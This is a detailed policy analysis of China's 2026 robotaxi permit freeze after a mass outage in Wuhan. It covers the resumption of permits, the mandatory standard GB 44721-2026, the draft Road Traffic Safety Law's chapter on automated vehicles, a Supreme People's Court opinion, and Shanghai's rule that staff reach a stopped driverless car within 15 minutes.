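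Cities kept writing rules during the freeze. On May 6, five weeks after the Wuhan cars stopped on fast elevated roads, Chongqing's industry, police and transport authorities issued trial rules for testing cars of Level 3 and above on expressways. Chongqing evidently expected the tests to go ahead eventually, although the rules alone did not put any cars on the road.

### The self-inspections and their results

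The inspections seem to have left much of the judgment to interested parties. The April 14 announcement told local authorities to examine their own supervision, and according to Nikkei, officials told companies to examine themselves. A company wants to get its cars back into service, and a city that has spent years attracting robotaxi operators may not want to find that it supervised them badly.

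Apollo Go's work in Dongguan, Guangdong province, gives some idea of what an inspection involved. According to Hu, the service there was reportedly holding safety drills and checking its vehicles, and would resume gradually afterward. Drills are useful because passengers in Wuhan waited so long for help, but a drill with two or three cars would not reproduce the problem there, where a hundred cars needed help at once.

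The industry-wide review ended in late June, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Bloomberg in The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). The authorities do not appear to have published its results, and it is unclear whether any company failed. Pony.ai's chief executive, James Peng, said his company had completed all the required safety evaluations, according to Pulse 2.0's *Pony AI*. This does not necessarily mean that Pony.ai passed them, and Peng was speaking about his own company's results.

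The most useful finding would have been how each operator's cars behave when they lose contact with the cloud platform. If all the fleets stop in their lanes, the weakness is industry-wide, but if only Baidu's cars do, most of the freeze was unnecessary. Regulators could have published this finding without revealing any company's source code.

### Permits return, one city at a time

Bloomberg reported the resumption on July 24. Its sources said permits were returning gradually and only in some cities. MIIT did not respond to questions.

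One of the first licenses after the freeze went to Momenta, a Chinese developer of driving software. Momenta announced on July 21 that it had recently received permission to test robotaxis on roads in Shenzhen. It was also testing in Shanghai, Suzhou, Wuxi, Munich and Abu Dhabi, according to 每日经济新闻's *Momenta Robotaxi获得深圳市智能网联汽车道路测试许可* (2026). The freeze therefore lasted about three months, or a little less if it began in late April.

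*Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that Momenta's permit covers technical tests but does not allow a commercial service without a safety driver, and presents this as a sign of the authorities' caution. But Momenta was new to Shenzhen, and Chinese cities normally make newcomers begin with road tests, so it might have received the same permit even if the Wuhan outage had not happened.

Tessier also writes that each city had to carry out its own safety evaluation before allowing new tests. This seems to be the only new condition reported, and its content is not public. A forthcoming mandatory safety standard was to set permanent national requirements.

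Shenzhen loosened its rules, lowering the barriers to entry and beginning to explore opening the whole city to robotaxis, according to Bloomberg. Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026) explains that the revised rules sort roads into tiers and support tests of fully driverless cars. The draft also encourages districts to recognize each other's test results, which would spare companies from repeating tests. A tiered system could be safer than a single list of open roads if officials strictly keep newcomers off the fast ones.

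Companies have since announced several more permits and launches:

| Date in 2026 | Company | City | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 21 | Momenta | Shenzhen | Road tests of Level 4 cars |
| October 26 | XPENG | Guangzhou | Citywide Level 4 demonstrations with paying passengers |
| October 26 | Volkswagen Anhui | Hefei | Road tests of Level 3 cars |
| November 16 | Pony.ai and Toyota | Guangzhou | Pilot operations with a new robotaxi model |
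| November 30 | Pony.ai | Changsha | Road tests of Level 4 cars |

The permit for XPENG, an electric carmaker, is the most significant because it goes beyond testing. *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou* (Monika, 2026) reports that the company can now try out its business model as well as its technology. *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (China Economic Review, 2026) describes the license as a final major test before an operator can win approval for commercial service. If cities could grant only test permits in July, that limit no longer applied in Guangzhou by October.

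Volkswagen's permit is weak evidence about the freeze, which covered only Level 4. The Guangzhou launch described in Gasgoo's *Pony.ai Launches 7th-Gen bZ4X Robotaxi Pilot Operations in Guangzhou* (2026) is better evidence that companies can add cars again, although Pony.ai may have received the necessary permission some time before the launch.

Pony.ai said in April that its preparations in Changsha were on schedule, but it got its permits there only seven months later. The freeze can't explain the whole wait, since Shenzhen was issuing permits by July. Changsha is in Hunan, which may have been more cautious after the Hello accident in Zhuzhou, another city in the province, or the company may have planned for late 2026 all along. At the end of November, Pony.ai was still working toward deployments in Hangzhou, Chongqing and Hengqin, a district of Zhuhai, according to *Pony.ai Wins Approval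 to Test Its Gen-7 Robotaxis in Changsha* (Faisal, 2026).

There is no good evidence that all cities have resumed. The Level 4 permits and launches announced since July come from only three cities, while more than 50 cities had their own rules by early 2025. More than three have probably resumed, because an operator has little reason to issue a press release when it gets plates for 20 more cars in a city where it already runs. Nobody seems to have announced a general end to the freeze, which is unsurprising because it began without an announcement.

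At a press event on July 27, MIIT said that more than 20,000 test and demonstration permits had been issued nationwide, according to an article carried by Xinhua (2026). This total covers all the years since the first permits, so it can't show a three-month gap in new ones. The ministry also reported 57,000 kilometers of open test roads and 220 million kilometers of test driving.

Vice Minister Xin Guobin gave the same two distances in October, according to a report carried by Guizhou's provincial broadcaster. China had roughly 4,500 robotaxis in 2025, according to Carscoops. If each drove 200 kilometers a day, they would add more than 70 million kilometers in three months. Either MIIT doesn't count most of that driving as testing, or Xin reused the summer's figures.

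### Whether a national pause was justified

Hu gives the main argument for the pause, calling it a safety audit that some would consider overdue and predicting that it would help build public trust in the longer run. The timing also favored a pause. According to The Wire China, in early 2026 XPENG was preparing road tests, Huawei was aiming for commercial robotaxis by 2028, and the ride-hailing company Caocao planned to deploy 100,000 robotaxis worldwide by 2030. A weakness that stops a tenth of a fleet is much less disruptive, and probably cheaper to fix, in a fleet of 1,000 cars than in one of 100,000.

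The pause was reasonable in April because regulators may not have known whether other companies' cars would fail in the same way, and it gave them time to find out before the fleets grew. But it did nothing about the thousands of robotaxis already on the road. If other operators' cars had the same weakness, they could still have stopped on an expressway during the pause. A rule keeping existing cars off fast roads until their operator had demonstrated a safe response to a lost connection would have reduced that risk more directly.

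Later events provide little support for the claim about trust. The authorities published neither the cause of the outage nor the results of the review, so a passenger deciding whether to ride in December knows hardly more than in April. People may still feel reassured that the government did something, but suspending a service can also annoy people who had no problem with it. Users in Dongguan, for example, complained that Apollo Go had disappeared.

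Han Xu argued that regulation should depend increasingly on each company's safety performance, operating record and technical ability, with tighter limits for weaker companies. ArenaEV reports that he wanted regulators to reward companies with solid records, as in aviation. WeRide would benefit from such a system, but the principle is sensible, because Baidu's outage on March 31 also delayed licenses for companies whose cars had kept driving.

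However, a company's past record is a poor guide to its risk of a mass outage. Before March 31, Apollo Go was the largest robotaxi service in China, and a regulator who judged companies by rides completed without serious injury might have given it more freedom than its rivals. Common-mode failures are so rare that a fleet can have an excellent record until its first one. Regulators who want to treat companies differently would need to test for such failures directly.

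The comparison with aviation also partly supports the regulators. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, authorities around the world grounded the model in March 2019, even at airlines with clean records, because the design might have been at fault. They let other models keep flying. By analogy, China should have stopped every car that used the same platform software as Apollo Go and let the others expand, provided it knew that the others worked differently. Aviation investigators also usually publish what went wrong, so other airlines and manufacturers can check for the same fault.

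Caixin reported in May that the large operators had kept their expansion targets. Pony.ai's chief financial officer, Wang Haojun, took a milder view than Han. He called stricter oversight and higher entry requirements a natural part of the move from pilots to large-scale service, and expected them to help companies that can prove they are safe. Pony.ai can take this view more easily because it already has permits in China's four largest cities. A startup waiting for its first permit earns nothing in the meantime and can't collect the test kilometers it needs for the next stage.

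Hu expected the pause to set the industry back, perhaps by a year or more. So far, the delay looks much shorter. During the freeze, Pony.ai raised its target for the end of 2026 from 3,000 cars to 3,500. XPENG had planned to begin trial operations later in 2026 and got permission in October.

The freeze still meant lost rides. If it kept 400 finished cars idle for 60 days, and each would have given 20 rides a day, the loss was 480,000 rides, about 15% of the 3.2 million that Apollo Go provided in the first quarter. That loss is tolerable for an industry that was already losing money, if the three months of checks found something.

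The main open question about the freeze is whether they did. A short national halt was defensible while the cause was unknown, but the case for holding back every company weakened each week, because regulators could have used that time to test how each one responded to a lost connection.

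## The national safety standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026

GB 44721-2026 is China's first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 automated driving systems. China's market regulator and its standards administration issued it on July 30, 2026, after MIIT organized the drafting, and it replaces a recommended standard from 2024. It covers vehicles that carry passengers or goods and excludes automated parking systems. From July 1, 2027, manufacturers seeking approval for a new Level 4 model in China will have to show, among other things, what the car does when it cannot continue its trip.

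A Level 4 car that routinely stops in a live traffic lane would probably fail GB 44721-2026. But the standard probably doesn't directly apply to robotaxis on pilot permits. Work on the standard began before the Wuhan outage.

### What a manufacturer has to prove

The system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver and must not create unreasonable risks for its users or anyone else on the road, according to Xinhua's *自动驾驶有了安全准入基线 从这些方面读懂新国标* (2026), which is based on an interview with Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters. This is stricter than matching the average human accident rate, because the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers.

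It is hard to prove that a system is at least as safe as a competent, attentive driver by driving it a long way. If such a driver has a serious accident once every 10 million kilometers, a fleet would have to drive about 30 million kilometers without one before its maker could be 95% confident that the system was at least as safe. Hello had driven about 70,000 kilometers by August 2025. A major software update can also make the kilometers driven before it much less informative.

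Manufacturers therefore have to write a safety file, a documented argument that the system is safe. 证券时报's *从“证明能开”到“证明安全” 首部L3/L4级自动驾驶强制性国标结束公示*, an article on the June 2026 draft, describes the file's structure as claim, argument and evidence. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car can leave an expressway safely after losing contact with the cloud platform. The argument could be that the car detects the loss within seconds, has a stored map of the exits and can still detect traffic in the neighboring lanes. The evidence would include track tests in which engineers cut the connection, and simulations of the same event in heavy traffic.

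According to Chaping's *开车可以不系安全带了？自动驾驶国标到底说了啥？* (2026), a commentary on the same draft, inspectors check whether the file is complete and whether they can trace and reproduce its evidence. The file must also explain what takes over when a part fails. For example, a maker could back up a laser sensor with a second one, or with radar and cameras.

Chaping adds that some functions may fail at most ten times in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each run 20 hours a day drives 7.3 million hours a year, so at that rate such a function would fail about once in 14 years across the whole fleet. That is an impressively low rate for random faults in single parts, but the limit provides little protection against common-mode failures such as a faulty update.

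The manufacturer must run simulation, track and road tests during development. A third-party laboratory then runs confirmation tests for approval, following the methods in three existing recommended standards, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). The test scenarios include electric bicycles, which Sun gives as an example of how the standard reflects Chinese traffic.

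Accounts differ on whether simulation is compulsory. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) lists it among the tests that companies must conduct before deployment, whereas China Central Television's *自动驾驶“安全底线”，定了！* (2026) calls it optional. Both could be right if manufacturers must run simulations during development but laboratories may leave them out of their own checks. Simulation would be especially useful for testing a lost connection, because deliberately disconnecting a hundred cars on a busy ring road would be irresponsible.

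Manufacturers' duties continue after they sell the car. They need a system for managing safety risks from design through production to use on the road. A file that was convincing at approval is therefore not enough if the cars later prove to have a dangerous fault.

### Where the car has to stop

Sun says a Level 3 car's minimal risk maneuver should aim to stop it safely at the roadside, where it does not obstruct traffic. A Level 4 car should aim for a safe area that does not obstruct traffic, which Sun calls the higher requirement. On an elevated road without a shoulder, a car stopped at the edge still blocks a lane, so a Level 4 car would presumably have to continue to an exit if it can.

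In 经济参考报's *适用于L3级和L4级 自动驾驶系统安全要求国标发布* (2026), Ji Xuehong, a professor at North China University of Technology, likewise says the maneuver requires the car to pull over instead of stopping in the middle of the road.

Because this is an aim, it allows for cases in which the car can't achieve it. According to Chaping, under the June draft a Level 3 car whose system has failed completely should stop safely in its own lane. A similar exception must exist for Level 4, because a car that has lost its steering or all its sensors cannot change lanes safely.

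A lane stop therefore seems acceptable as a last resort but not as the normal response to every fault. The manufacturer would have to show that the car could do nothing better. That would be difficult if the car's sensors and steering still worked, since under the June draft Level 4 systems should also be able to change lanes around obstacles, turn around and reverse.

The draft's rules for lane changes show why it matters whether the car slows down before or after changing lanes. One second after the car has changed lanes, a vehicle behind it must not have to brake harder than 3 meters per second squared. Even if the lane looks empty, the software must allow for a vehicle approaching at 30 km/h above the speed limit, or 110 km/h on a road with an 80 km/h limit. Braking at 3 meters per second squared, that vehicle would get about 32 meters closer to a robotaxi moving at 60 km/h before matching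 its speed, and about 63 meters closer if the robotaxi had already slowed to 40 km/h.

If these limits also apply during a minimal risk maneuver, a car that brakes first will have far fewer usable gaps for changing lanes. A car should normally change lanes before it slows down, which is possible only if the software is not already set to stop the car where it is.

The standard forbids only unreasonable risks, so Chaping goes too far in concluding that the benchmark requires a car to recognize every object without error. The June draft does require the car to recognize and respond to police cars, fire engines and ambulances on duty. This requirement helps much less unless the car also stops in a good place, because a car stopped across a street can recognize an ambulance and still be in its way, as in San Francisco.

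### When the connection or the remote staff fail

Under the June draft, a Level 4 system may not rely on remote assistance to drive, and must keep doing all the driving itself while it receives assistance. Remote staff can advise the car, but it must remain safe if they don't respond.

ifeng gives the rule that bears most directly on Wuhan. When communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the system must use its on-board equipment to carry out a reasonable control strategy, and cannot leave the problem to remote staff. This is ifeng's paraphrase of the June draft, so the exact wording may be narrower. The final standard also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode, but the published summaries do not repeat the rule on unstable communication.

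The rule's effect depends largely on what counts as reasonable. It would be nearly useless if a manufacturer could satisfy it by programming the car to brake wherever it is. Read together with the requirement to aim for a safe area, the rule should mean that the car drives out of traffic before stopping, if it still can.

The draft would allow a car to check with remote staff at dark traffic lights, as Waymo's cars do, but it would require the car to respond sensibly when staff answer late. A car that waits in the intersection for 20 minutes has arguably relied on remote staff to solve the problem, even though it kept controlling its own steering and brakes.

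### Start dates and the position of pilot cars

Under the February 2026 draft, new models applying for type approval from July 1, 2027 would have to comply, according to SESEC (2026), a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Models already approved would have to comply from the 13th month after that date, or roughly July 2028. The final standard keeps the July 2027 date. It probably also keeps the extra year for existing models, since Chinese vehicle standards often allow one, but the summaries of the final text do not mention it.

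It is less clear whether any of this applies to the robotaxis now on the road. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* explains that nobody may produce, sell, import or provide products or services that violate a mandatory standard. Taken alone, the word "services" could include a taxi company running cars on a pilot permit.

Most of the evidence suggests that the standard does not apply to pilot cars without type approval. Both of SESEC's dates refer to type approval, and many pilot cars run on temporary plates under a city's test rules without type approval for their automated driving system. Xinhua describes the standard as a baseline for admitting products to the market, and says MIIT will now manage admission more strictly. City pilots such as Xiamen's are based on the ministries' 2021 trial rules instead.

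Rules from Xinjiang, in China's far west, support this reading. Since September 30, 2026, they have required pilot cars to comply with GB 44497-2024, the mandatory standard for recording automated driving data. This requirement would be redundant if mandatory standards automatically applied to every pilot car, although officials sometimes repeat existing obligations for clarity.

The standard therefore most likely applies to models seeking type approval, and to pilot cars only where other rules require it. Shanghai's October 2026 rules may do so for mature services, because they require vehicles to be approved and registered before commercial operation. If so, a company would have to meet the standard before running a commercial service there with a new model after July 2027. Cars still in the test or demonstration stage might not have to meet it.

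This gap is serious because it could leave fleets like the one in Wuhan on the road for years without proof that they can handle a lost connection. Cities could close it before 2027 by making the rules on stopping and communication a condition of their permits. The full standard may be too demanding for a car still under development, but those two rules matter as soon as it carries passengers on an expressway.

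Type approval would also slow later changes. The June draft counts the software, sensors, operating limits and minimal risk maneuver among the features that determine whether two vehicles are the same approved type. This should stop a manufacturer from quietly replacing a tested maneuver with a cheaper one, but a company that wants to fix a bad maneuver after an outage could also have to wait for officials to review the fix.

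### The Wuhan stops under the standard

The standard was not yet in force on March 31, 2026, so Baidu cannot have breached it that day. If the same events happened to an approved Level 4 model after July 2027, whether they breached the standard would depend partly on which of the reported triggers was the actual cause.

If the cars lost contact with the cloud platform, they would most clearly have breached the requirement to aim for a safe area, and next most clearly the rule on unstable communication. Baidu could argue that the cars handled the failure on their own, as the June draft demands, by braking to a stop without help. That argument is weak for cars with working sensors, because a competent taxi driver who lost radio contact wouldn't stop in the fast lane, and the cars then needed staff or police to get them out of it.

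A false alarm in the self-check is a harder case. If the software detects what appears to be a total failure of the main computer or sensors, stopping immediately may be right, so each stop could comply. The breach would then lie in the safety file and the manufacturer's risk management, because the manufacturer should have considered what happens when the self-check wrongly detects a failure in a working car. If the alarm concerned only the connection or a minor part, the car should still have driven to a safe area.

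If a faulty update caused the alarm, a second mandatory standard, GB 44496-2024, would also be relevant. It covers software updates, including those sent over the air, and has applied to models newly seeking type approval since July 1, 2026.

The standard fits the unconfirmed story about Baidu's engineers least well. A command to halt is not a failure of the automated driving system, and an employee who gives one isn't necessarily providing remote assistance. Regulators could still argue that a car that stops in a traffic lane on command is no longer doing all the driving itself. A stronger objection would be that the manufacturer failed to control a foreseeable risk after putting the cars on the road, since one mistaken command could endanger passengers in a hundred cars.

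However, this duty falls on the vehicle's manufacturer, which may not be the company that runs the platform. Hello, for example, reportedly bought cars from Baidu. When an operator's employees send commands to cars that another company built, the operator's permit seems a better way to regulate reckless commands than the vehicle's type approval.

Compliance is easier to judge for the lane stops than for the triggers. At least one car, Luka's, could apparently still move. Stopping it in an expressway lane would not comply with the standard unless Baidu could show that the software was justified in treating the car's own sensors or controls as unreliable.

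Cars that comply with the standard could still fail together in a mass outage. None of the published accounts mentions a test in which many cars lose the same service at once, and type approval covers a vehicle model, not the size of a fleet. The standard would make each stop safer, but it would not ensure that traffic keeps moving or that rescue crews arrive. Shanghai's rules address part of the rescue problem.

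### What changed after the outage

MIIT had the committee for automotive standards start work on the standard in 2025, the year two Level 3 models received conditional approval. The new standard builds on one from 2024, which already covered driving, human-machine interaction and what happens when the system can't continue, according to Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024).

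MIIT published the first draft on February 12, 2026, and accepted comments until April 13. The Wuhan outage happened less than two weeks before that deadline, so the drafters knew about it when they revised the text. MIIT announced the revised draft on June 16, and Xinhua reported a final one-week comment period, from June 17 to 24.

| Requirement | February draft | June draft | Final standard |
|---|---|---|---|
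| Leave the traffic before stopping | Yes, reported for Level 3 | Yes, reported for Level 3 | Yes, for Levels 3 and 4 |
| Safety file and confirmation tests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No reliance on remote assistance for driving | Not reported | Yes | Covers remote assistance, details not reported |
| On-board response to unstable communication | Not reported | Yes | Not reported |
| Start date | July 1, 2027 (proposed) | July 1, 2027 (proposed) | July 1, 2027 |

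The February draft already included the requirement most relevant to the Wuhan outage. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reports that if the driver ignored a takeover request, a Level 3 car would have to move to a place where it did not hinder traffic and stop there. The safety file and the confirmation tests also predate the outage. SESEC describes both in the February draft, as does IGARR's *China* (2026), a regulatory notice dated five days before the cars stopped.

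Lexiscn's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) lists 18 revisions in the June draft, including new technical requirements for Level 4. These are almost certainly changes from the 2024 standard rather than from the February draft, because one of them is a revised title that the February draft already had.

If the Wuhan outage prompted any changes to the standard, the most likely ones are the rules on remote assistance and unstable communication. They closely address the suspected failure, and no account of the February draft mentions them. The evidence is weak, though, because the February coverage focused on Level 3, where a person in the car is the backup and remote help matters less. An ifeng article about the outage discusses the communication rule but does not report that the drafters added it in response.

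China led the drafting of a United Nations regulation on automated driving systems that was approved in June 2026, according to Economic Daily's *为自动驾驶系好安全带* (2026). MIIT says the Chinese standard covers all of the UN regulation's core technical requirements. Some of the changes to the standard between February and June may therefore have come from the international negotiations, and would have happened without the Wuhan outage.

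In February, MIIT proposed that the standard take effect on July 1, 2027, and it kept that date after the outage. This gives manufacturers time to redesign and test their cars, but city permits and local rules govern robotaxis for the 15 months after the outage.

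## The draft road traffic law and Shanghai's rules for stopped driverless cars

A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law would make manufacturers and importers responsible for traffic violations that occur while their cars are driving themselves. Separate rules in Shanghai, in force since October 30, 2026, require staff to go to a stopped driverless car within 15 minutes. If a hundred cars stopped again as they did in Wuhan, without injuring anyone, the fines under the draft law would probably total no more than 50,000 yuan (about $7,100), far less than a suspension would cost the company.

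### Where the bill stands

The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the draft on June 11, 2026, according to MLex's *China cabinet approves Road Traffic Safety Law overhaul to spur autonomous driving* (2026). The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, began its first reading on August 25. The draft has 170 articles in nine chapters, according to Yang's *China proposes new safety rules for autonomous vehicles and electric bicycles* (2026). One chapter, Articles 95 to 103, covers automated vehicles, which no national law has covered before, according to Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law*.

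The legislature accepted public comments on the draft until September 26, as MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. On November 21 the bill was still a draft, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature, predicts in its preview *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) that the bill will pass after three reviews. Only the first seems to have taken place, so the law is unlikely to pass before 2027. The draft leaves the law's start date blank.

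### What Articles 95 to 103 require

Article 95 of the *Road Traffic Safety Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised Draft)*, in an unofficial translation, defines an automated vehicle as one that continuously performs the whole driving task in place of the driver under its design operating conditions. The definition covers both Level 3 and Level 4, and the chapter treats them alike. A function that does only part of the driving counts as driver assistance. Cars with only driver assistance follow the ordinary rules, as do automated cars while the automation is off.

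Under Article 96, a company that wants approval to make or import an automated vehicle model must first have it pass a qualified laboratory's test of whether it obeys traffic rules. A separate mandatory standard will probably set out the details of the test. That standard went out for public comment on September 3 and would take effect a year after publication. A laboratory that fakes results would pay 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, and regulators could halt the use of the software versions concerned.

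Once the police have registered a car, its automated driving system may drive it within the operating conditions. The manufacturer must ensure that nobody can switch the system on outside those conditions. This rule would not have helped much in Wuhan, because the cars had presumably started their trips under permitted conditions. The chapter doesn't specify what a car must do if conditions change during a trip. The national safety standard covers that.

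This part of the law may not cover pilot cars on temporary plates, just as the safety standard probably does not, because the test is a condition for product approval. Article 97, on violations, would more likely apply, since it depends only on whether the automation was active.

Under Article 97, the manufacturer or importer must deal with any violation that occurs while the automation is active. If a private Level 3 car speeds while driving itself, for example, the police would send the ticket to the manufacturer, not the owner. A manufacturer that thinks the automation had nothing to do with the violation must prove it. That seems fair, because the manufacturer normally understands the software and its records much better than the police do.

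Article 98 also lets the police retrieve a car's records after a crash and requires the manufacturer to cooperate. Article 100 requires manufacturers to provide data for traffic management and for investigating violations, so the police could ask for the records of a hundred stopped cars even if none had hit anything. Neither article requires anyone to publish the findings.

Article 99 requires compulsory liability insurance and leaves the details to the State Council. Under Article 102, manufacturers must train owners and managers, supply manuals and videos on emergencies, and advertise truthfully. These duties do not cover taxi passengers, who most needed instructions during the Wuhan outage.

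Article 101, the strongest provision, would require the Ministry of Public Security to organize safety assessments of automated driving functions with other ministries. If a system posed a road safety risk, the authorities would order its manufacturer to suspend it or stop using it altogether, and to recall or repair the cars, even if there had been no crash.

The chapter has no rules for remote staff and does not mention robotaxi operators. An operator has duties under the chapter only if it is also the manufacturer, importer, owner or manager of the cars. This is a serious omission for a law meant to support large fleets, because the operator runs the platform and decides how many people are available to help. Article 103 leaves the procedure for violations to later rules from the Ministry of Public Security, and those rules could fill part of the gap.

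### Paying a fine and paying for a crash

Caixin's *China Aims to Clarify Liability for Autonomous Cars* (2026) reports that the draft would hold carmakers or importers legally responsible for violations in automated mode. The draft handles compensation for crashes separately, so this responsibility does not mean the manufacturer would pay for every crash.

If a robotaxi runs a red light and injures a cyclist who did nothing wrong, the manufacturer deals with the fine. Under Article 91, the compulsory insurer pays the cyclist up to its limit, and the "motor vehicle party" pays the rest. That party would usually be the robotaxi's operator, although the draft doesn't state this explicitly. The operator pays less if the cyclist was partly at fault, and no more than 10% if the robotaxi's side was not at fault at all. Under Article 93, manufacturers and sellers are also liable if a defect in their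 product caused the crash or made the damage worse.

When two motor vehicles collide, the parties share the cost according to fault. For example, a driver in Wuhan who ran into a stopped robotaxi might have done 20,000 yuan of damage to their own car. If the robotaxi's compulsory insurance pays the first 2,000 yuan and the robotaxi's side bears 40% of the fault, that side owes 40% of the remaining 18,000 yuan, or 7,200 yuan. The driver bears the other 10,800 yuan.

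The draft does not define fault for automated cars, which is hard to do when nobody is driving. Police could ask whether the car broke a traffic rule, whether a careful human driver would have done better, or whether the operator maintained and supervised the car properly. If a robotaxi with working sensors stopped in a fast lane, police might find that the operator had maintained and supervised it properly but that a careful human driver would have done better.

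Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) cites unnamed experts who think the revision clarifies liability. It does so for fines, but for compensation it mostly applies the rules for human drivers to driverless cars, so courts will have to settle the difficult cases.

### The Supreme People's Court opinion

On September 7, 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion with 24 provisions on disputes involving artificial intelligence. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, judges are to decide compensation for automated-driving crashes under the Civil Code and the Road Traffic Safety Law, as set out in Article 11. The revision of the traffic law hasn't passed, so the existing version applies for now.

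Victims can claim against the producer or seller if a defect caused the crash. If a car had only driver assistance, and a defect and the driver's mistake together caused the harm, victims can claim against both the driver and the company. The opinion also provides remedies for people misled about how automated a car is.

The most useful part of the opinion lets a court require manufacturers, sellers, operators or anyone else who controls the data to provide a true and complete copy of the records when it needs them to determine the cause of a crash. Unlike the chapter in the draft law, the opinion specifically includes operators. This could help the two people injured in Zhuzhou if they have to prove a defect.

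It might even reveal the cause of the Wuhan outage. A driver who hit one of the stopped robotaxis could sue and ask the court to order Baidu to hand over the car's records, which may show whether the car lost its connection or received a command. But such claims are small, and Baidu could settle them before a judge orders anything. A court might also decide it can divide the fault without knowing why the robotaxi stopped. A passenger whose car stopped without a collision could not get the records this way, because the power applies to finding the cause of a crash.

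### Shanghai's 15-minute rule

Three Shanghai agencies, responsible for industry, transport and policing, issued the city's new measures on October 27, 2026, and published them on November 3. The measures run until October 29, 2031. Article 15 covers stopped cars, the problem that stranded passengers in Wuhan. A driverless car that cannot continue must carry out a minimal risk response, and if it is immobilized, staff must be sent to it within 15 minutes.

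*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* summarizes the rule without making clear whether "dispatched" means that staff must arrive within 15 minutes or only set out within that time. If they only have to set out, an operator could comply even while its crew is stuck in the traffic jam that the cars caused.

On either reading, the rule requires much more than passengers got in Wuhan. Zhou had waited an hour and a half without seeing anyone from the company, six times the 15-minute deadline. Lu waited more than two hours, over eight times the deadline. The Red Star News passenger left after about ten minutes, before the deadline would have passed.

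The rule covers test and demonstration vehicles. It may also apply to paid services, because the consultation draft of Shanghai's measures counted commercial operation as part of "testing and demonstration". That draft also tied the requirements to the level of automation, the stage of the pilot and the riskiness of the road, which would allow stricter conditions on elevated expressways.

Article 25 requires immediate suspension and a report after specified serious crashes or events, which the summary does not list. A repeat of the Wuhan outage might not trigger the article if only deaths and serious injuries count, but if a mass stoppage without injuries also counts, the article would hurt an operator much more than any fine.

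### Staff for a hundred stopped cars

Article 20 of the Shanghai measures requires one remote safety officer per car by default. With approval, an operator can reduce this to one officer for every three cars, the same minimum as in Jiangmen.

These officers would make a large difference if the cars were still connected. If each car takes five minutes and no officer has more than three, they can deal with all 100 within 15 minutes. In a larger fleet, the stopped cars would be split among more than 34 officers. With 1,000 cars on the road, at least 334 officers would be on duty, and if the 100 stopped cars were scattered among them, most officers with a stopped car would have only one.

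If the cars had lost contact with the platform, as seems most likely in Wuhan, neither 34 nor 100 officers could move them. The officers could still telephone passengers, which would be an improvement. Chongqing's ordinance, in force since November 1, expressly includes remote takeover by a safety officer through a cloud platform. That method would also fail if a hundred cars lost contact with the platform at once.

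The 15-minute rule is more robust because it relies on people who travel to the car. The operator would need to know where to send them, but each car's last reported position should be enough.

The cost depends on what staff have to do at each stopped car. In the earlier example, a crew needed half an hour to clear a car, so reaching all 100 cars within the deadline would take 100 crews. An operator could save money by separating rescue from towing. If one person in a small vehicle could reach a car, set up a warning and get the passengers to safety in five minutes, including the journey, 34 people could attend to all 100 cars within the deadline. Five minutes is optimistic on a jammed ring road, and the police might have to hold back traffic before anyone could safely get out.

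Other local rules from 2026 address parts of the same problem. Pingshan, a district of Shenzhen, requires additional safeguards on expressways and sets its own crash-reporting duties. Xinjiang's measures recognize both remote officers and officers in the car, and set different qualification thresholds. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* summarizes these rules and those in Jiangmen and Chongqing, but its summaries mention no deadline for reaching a stopped car.

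### Whether Wuhan prompted the new rules

The revision of the traffic law predates the outage. Government agencies asked for public comments on proposed updates in 2015 and 2021, according to NPC Observer, and the 2021 version included a provision on testing, selling and using automated vehicles. The current law dates from 2003, and lawmakers have made only three limited amendments to it since.

The Wuhan outage may still have influenced the draft's timing or some of its content. The State Council approved the draft ten weeks after the outage, and a single provision in 2021 had become a chapter of nine articles by 2026. Article 101, on suspending risky systems, is the article most likely to have been added because of the outage. But the industry also grew enormously in those five years, which could be enough to explain the longer chapter.

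The stated aims suggest that the chapter responds more to the industry's growth than to the outage. MLex's summary of the cabinet meeting lists legal status, liability and large-scale commercialization as the main issues, along with a general call to address emerging safety risks. Xinhua's report on the first reading does not mention Wuhan. The chapter also does not cover stopped cars, remote staff or fleet-wide failures, and one would expect it to cover at least one of these if the outage had shaped it.

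Shanghai also needed new rules by October 31, 2026, regardless of the Wuhan outage, because the city government's previous measures, in effect since November 1, 2021, were due to expire that day. The 15-minute rule is more likely than the timing to reflect Wuhan's influence, because it closely matches what went wrong there. But any regulator who thought carefully about driverless cars might have come up with the same rule.

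### Who would answer for a stoppage without injuries

If the events of March 31 happened again after the draft became law, Article 97 would hold the manufacturer responsible for any violations. But the cars might not have committed any. Stopping in a traffic lane by choice is an offense but breaking down is not, and the manufacturer could argue that the cars had broken down.

The draft law does not make anyone responsible for a driver's breakdown duties when a car has no driver. Under Article 65, the driver of a broken-down car must move it out of the way or, if that is too difficult, take the people in it to a safe place and set up a warning. On intercity expressways, Article 83 requires a warning sign 150 meters behind the car. A robotaxi can switch on its hazard lights, but it can't place a sign or lead passengers to the shoulder. Apollo Go told passengers to stay inside. The later rules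 under Article 103 would be a good place to assign these duties.

A manufacturer might also argue that the automation switched itself off once the car stopped, so the ordinary rules applied. That argument should fail, because the automation determined where the car stopped.

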